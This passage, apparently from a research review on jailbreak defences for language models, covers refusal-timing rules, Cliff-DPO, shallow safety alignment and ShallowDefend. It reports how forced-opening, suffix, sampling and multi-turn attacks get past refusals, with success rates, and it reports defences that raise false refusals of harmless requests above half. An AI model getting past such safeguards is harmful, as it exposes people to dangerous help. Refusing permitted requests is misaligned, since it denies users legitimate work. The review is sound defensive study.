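| Multi-turn | 5.0% → 5.0% | 5.0% → 5.0% | 40.0% → 40.0% | 18.3% → 18.3% | 17.1% → 17.1% |

The rule stopped nearly all the template attacks and none of the multi-turn ones. If the rule ran as described, the margin must have fallen below zero within five tokens in all 41 successful multi-turn attacks, and the model then complied anyway.

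The rule showed a related weakness against the suffix attack on Mistral. The average margin over the first five tokens separated successful from failed attacks well, but the rule stopped only 2 of the 34 successful ones because zero was the wrong threshold. A classifier trained on 13 features of how the margin changed over time reached a pooled AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.784 for the time of the first crossing, so a better rule is probably possible.

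False alarms depend heavily on the format of the request. The rule prevented about two thirds of the successful attacks, but it also halted 46.0% of harmless requests written in the attack formats, so much of what it detects is the format. Park and colleagues also tried halting only when the margin before the first token was below 6.3. False alarms fell to 12.6%, but the cut in attack success shrank from 26.5 to 17.1 percentage points. Nearly all the remaining false alarms came from Mistral, where the rate fell only from 45.6% to 44.4%.

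The rule raised no false alarms on plain harmless requests. This is strange, because the rule halts every response that lacks an early sign of refusal, and a helpful answer shouldn't contain one. Taken at face value, the result means that the margin also dipped below zero in every harmless answer. A brief dip would then be weak evidence of refusal, which would also explain the multi-turn failures. Park and colleagues present the rule as a test of their measurements, not as a complete defence.

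A classifier that reads the response as it streams can recognise harm only after the model has written some harmful text, and by then refusal may have been unlikely for a long time. CARE (2025), which Park and colleagues discuss as related work, detects harm during generation and then rolls the response back.

### Protecting a refusal from random sampling

Sampling can also avoid a refusal by chance. When Qi and colleagues varied the sampling settings over repeated attempts, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses to 54.9% of one set of harmful requests and 84.3% of another.

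Refusal-gated decoding, the method of Howard and colleagues, generates the opening greedily so that random sampling can't displace a refusal. The method works only for refusals that start with a familiar phrase, so it would miss one that comes after several sentences of an answer. It would also preserve some false refusals that random sampling would have avoided.

### Preference training on single cliff tokens

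To reduce reasoning errors, Ko and colleagues trained models to avoid cliff tokens, where the estimated probability of success drops sharply. They adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. In their version, Cliff-DPO, each pair is two possible next tokens after the same prefix.

To build the pairs, they searched for cliffs in solutions to 7,473 grade-school problems. At each cliff, they took the model's ten most probable tokens and sampled 64 continuations from each. They paired every candidate that did not count as a cliff with the cliff token itself. The loss for one pair is

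−log σ( β·log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β·log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

where w is the better token, l is the cliff token, π and π₀ are their probabilities in the trained and original models, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. It falls as the model shifts probability from the cliff token to the better one.

Ko and colleagues trained separate copies of a model on deterministic cliffs (near-certain tokens), uncertain cliffs, and sampled-off cliffs (tokens that were not the most probable). The table shows the gain in accuracy in percentage points, averaged across two sets of grade-school problems and one set of competition problems.

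| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic cliffs | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Uncertain cliffs | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Sampled-off cliffs | 0.7 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Uncertain, reduced to the size of the deterministic set | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Sampled-off, reduced in the same way | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary DPO on whole solutions | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| cDPO, which weights tokens by how critical they seem | 2.3 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

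With all the available pairs, uncertain and sampled-off cliffs gave larger gains than deterministic ones in every model, but they also supplied several times as many pairs. With equal numbers of tokens, the advantage shrank to about one point or less, and in the smallest Llama model the deterministic cliffs did slightly better. The type of cliff therefore matters less than it appears to when all the pairs are used.

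Deterministic cliffs are poor training material because a small change d in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)d. The deterministic cliff tokens had an average probability of 0.999, which gives 0.001d. The uncertain ones in the larger Llama model averaged 0.564, which gives 0.246d, about 250 times as much. In tests on new cliffs, training lowered the probability of deterministic cliff tokens by at most 0.06 percentage points, compared with up to 4.99 for uncertain ones and 2.72 for sampled-off ones. The possible gain was also small, because a nearly certain token can't lower the success probability by much.

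Cliff-DPO beat ordinary DPO while updating far fewer tokens, about 4,000 to 47,000 for a single type of cliff, compared with 2 to 3 million for ordinary DPO. These counts exclude the computation used to find the cliffs. Ordinary DPO needed 64 solutions per problem, while Cliff-DPO needed 64 continuations from nearly every token of a solution and hundreds more at each cliff.

cDPO, from Lin and colleagues, did about as well as Cliff-DPO overall without the token-by-token resampling. It estimates which tokens are critical by comparing a model trained on right solutions with one trained on wrong solutions. Both methods' results suggest that concentrating on certain tokens helps. But Ko and colleagues did not train on pairs of tokens from random positions, so we don't know how much choosing cliffs in particular helps. They also tested only mathematics, so any harm to performance on other tasks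 is unmeasured.

### Training on corrections, and protecting the first tokens

In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of a model's responses, so they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after starting a harmful answer. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model on the refusal alone, and otherwise they put between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal. They also trained the model on its own earlier responses to harmless requests, to keep those unchanged.

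| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening, 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening, 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, two sets of requests | 36.5%, 65.6% | 18.4%, 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, two sets of requests | 54.9%, 84.3% | 11.3%, 1.0% |

The forced-opening attack closely resembles the training examples, so its near disappearance is the least surprising result. The results for the other two attacks are better evidence that the training generalised. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The comparison is with the original model, though, so it doesn't separate the effect of the corrections from that of more training on refusals.

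Qi and colleagues also tried protecting the first tokens when a developer later trains the model on something else. Ordinary training pushes up the probability of each token in the new data. Their version multiplies the push by

2σ(−β·g)

where g is how far the token's log-probability has already risen above its value in the original model. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Suppose g is 2, meaning that the token is now about seven times as probable as before. The push falls to 4% of its usual strength if it is the third token, but stays at 90% if it is the thirtieth.

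Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 88.9% after ordinary training on harmful answers, but 4.6% when the first tokens were protected. Training on harmless dialogue summaries raised attack success to 23.4% without the protection and 3.2% with it. The protection lowered the summary score only from 51.7 to 50.1, but it lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics more, from 41.7% to 37.4%. For a Gemma model, it barely lowered performance on any of the three harmless tasks.

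### Choosing examples by the refusal cliff

A location can also guide the choice of training examples. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* proposes *Cliff-as-a-Judge*, which scores each harmful request by how far a probe's refusal score falls from its plateau during the chain of thought to the end of the reasoning. The researchers then train the model on the requests with the largest falls, which were 700 of about 40,000 examples, or 1.7%. The paper's introduction gives 1.3%, but that would be about 520 examples.

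The table compares this with three larger training sets. Each cell gives the results for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, first the one based on Llama (8 billion parameters) and then the one based on Qwen (7 billion).

| Training set | Examples | Attack success, JailbreakBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0%, 31.2% | 19.0%, 38.0% | 42.7%, 45.4% |
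| Whole collection | about 40,000 | 2.5%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% | 40.7%, 42.9% |
| Chosen by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0%, 2.5% | 5.2%, 2.4% | 40.8%, 43.4% |
| Chosen by a judge model | 5,616 | 4.0%, 1.5% | 6.5%, 1.8% | 40.8%, 43.7% |
| Largest refusal cliffs | 700 | 5.0%, 3.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% | 41.7%, 44.7% |

Training on the whole collection made both models safer than training on the 700 examples, but it also lowered their scores more on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Scores fell by 2.0 and 2.5 points with the whole collection, and by 1.0 and 0.7 with the 700 examples. On a second test of reasoning, the differences were small and inconsistent.

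Training on any 700 examples would probably disturb a model less than training on 40,000. It might also give much of the safety benefit, because these models already refuse many harmful requests. The comparison doesn't include a random set of 700, so it can't show how much choosing examples by the cliff helped. It also includes no test for false refusals, which any training on refusals might increase.

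Even a clear improvement over random examples wouldn't show that refusal is lost at the closing tokens. If the plateau only reflects a harmful topic, a large fall would still pick out harmful requests that the model is about to answer. Those requests would be useful training examples wherever the model made its decision.

### Confining training to 50 words

Safety training can also target certain words wherever they occur. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, trained models on only 100 harmful requests and restricted the loss to 50 "safety tokens". They first made a "teacher" by adding the refusal direction to a copy of the model at every position, which made it refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. As the teacher refused harmless requests, they recorded the 200 tokens at each step whose probability had risen most compared with the original model. They chose the 50 that appeared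 most often as the safety tokens.

The model being trained then writes its own responses to the harmful requests. At every step, the loss is

Σ p_s(v)·log[p_s(v)/p_t(v)]

summed over the 50 safety tokens, where p_s is the trained model's probability and p_t the teacher's. Summed over the whole vocabulary, this would be the KL divergence, which is smallest when the two models agree. The partial sum behaves differently. Each term is smallest when p_s is p_t/e, or about 37% of the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, the loss pulls the trained model towards 0.33. The model therefore learns a weaker version of the teacher's refusals, which may be one reason why the training does so little damage.

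| Model | Average attack success, before → after | Average general ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% → 0.91% | 71.68 → 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% → 1.48% | 68.90 → 69.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% → 4.06% | 63.61 → 62.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% → 3.54% | 63.64 → 63.18 |

The models were already fairly safe on these seven benchmarks, and the improvement in the Llama models is small. A direct comparison with untargeted training is more informative, and shows that restricting the loss helped to preserve ability in competition mathematics and coding. When Li and colleagues applied the loss to the whole vocabulary instead, the average score on these tasks was lower for all four models, by 0.4 and 0.9 points for the Qwen models and 3.9 and 2.3 for the Llama models.

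Training on badly chosen tokens can make a model much less safe. When Li and colleagues chose tokens from the original Llama-3-8B's responses instead of the teacher's, most were line breaks, and training on them raised attack success on JailbreakBench from 1% to 75%. The EOPSA study had a milder version of this problem, since most of the tokens where its two models differed had no clear bearing on safety. A large difference between two models is therefore not enough to identify a token worth training on.

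The choice also depends on how much of each refusal the search covers. When the search covered only the first token, it found words such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". When it covered the first seven, it also found words that explain a refusal, such as "illegal" and "unethical". The main results include no test of harmless requests that sound harmful, which is an important gap when the teacher refuses everything.

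### Moving the decision to an explicit assessment

*ShallowDefend* adds a decision point to each turn of a conversation. The model writes an assessment of the user's intent, then a label such as "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning on conversations already known to be harmful or harmless. One reward depends only on whether the label in the final turn is right and a reply follows it. The other uses a judge model to assess the reply, and allows the model to redirect the user safely as a third option.

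They compared the method with six others trained on the same data. In the table, "safe" is the average share of safe responses over five sets of multi-turn attacks. The false refusal columns cover XSTest and XSB, two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The strongest of the six other methods was X-Boundary for Llama and MUSE-D for Qwen.

| Model and training | Safe | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, XSB |
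|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, new format without training | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama, label reward | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama, judge reward | 92.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Llama, strongest other method | 86.3% | 16.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen, new format without training | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen, label reward | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
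| Qwen, judge reward | 87.6% | 16.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen, strongest other method | 85.7% | 20.4% | 40.9% |

With the label reward, both models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, which for Qwen is over three times the original rate. The paper nevertheless calls the loss in helpfulness modest. Comparing the judge reward with the strongest other method is fairer, because their false refusal rates on XSB are within two points of each other for both models. In that comparison, the judge reward's safety advantage is 6.6 points for Llama and 1.9 for Qwen.

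Scores for knowledge, mathematics and instruction following barely changed, but those tests bypass the chat format, so they would miss most changes in how the model behaves in conversation. On a test of conversation quality scored from 1 to 10, Llama's score fell from 6.20 to 5.86 with the label reward and to 5.21 with the judge reward. Qwen's score rose from 6.08 to 7.36 with the label reward and to 6.96 with the judge reward, but the new format had already raised it to at least 7.20 before training.

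Several experiments test whether the decision itself matters. In one, the researchers trained Llama only on the tokens up to the decision, not on the reply. The resulting model was more robust than one trained on all the tokens, with somewhat more false refusals and no loss in answer quality. In another, they removed the decision but kept the assessment. Safety fell on all five sets of attacks, and against attacks written by people it fell below that of the original model. Removing only the assessment reduced safety much less but increased false refusals.

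They also overwrote the decision label in 104 harmful conversations. With the label set to "refuse", even the untrained models always gave a safe reply. With the label set to "comply", the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones remained far safer. Training had therefore changed the reply as well as the label.

Random sampling rarely changed the decision the models had been trained to make. The researchers sampled 12 responses to each of 104 harmful requests at varied settings, and the trained models switched to "comply" in at most 0.2% of cases. In the untrained Llama model, about two thirds of the responses that switched were harmful.

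The protection is weaker if harmful text follows the decision. When the researchers set the label to "refuse" and then inserted the start of a harmful answer, the untrained models lost most of their safety within a few tokens. The trained Llama model resisted short insertions and weakened gradually as the insertions grew longer. The trained Qwen model did only slightly better than its untrained version, and the difference disappeared with longer insertions.
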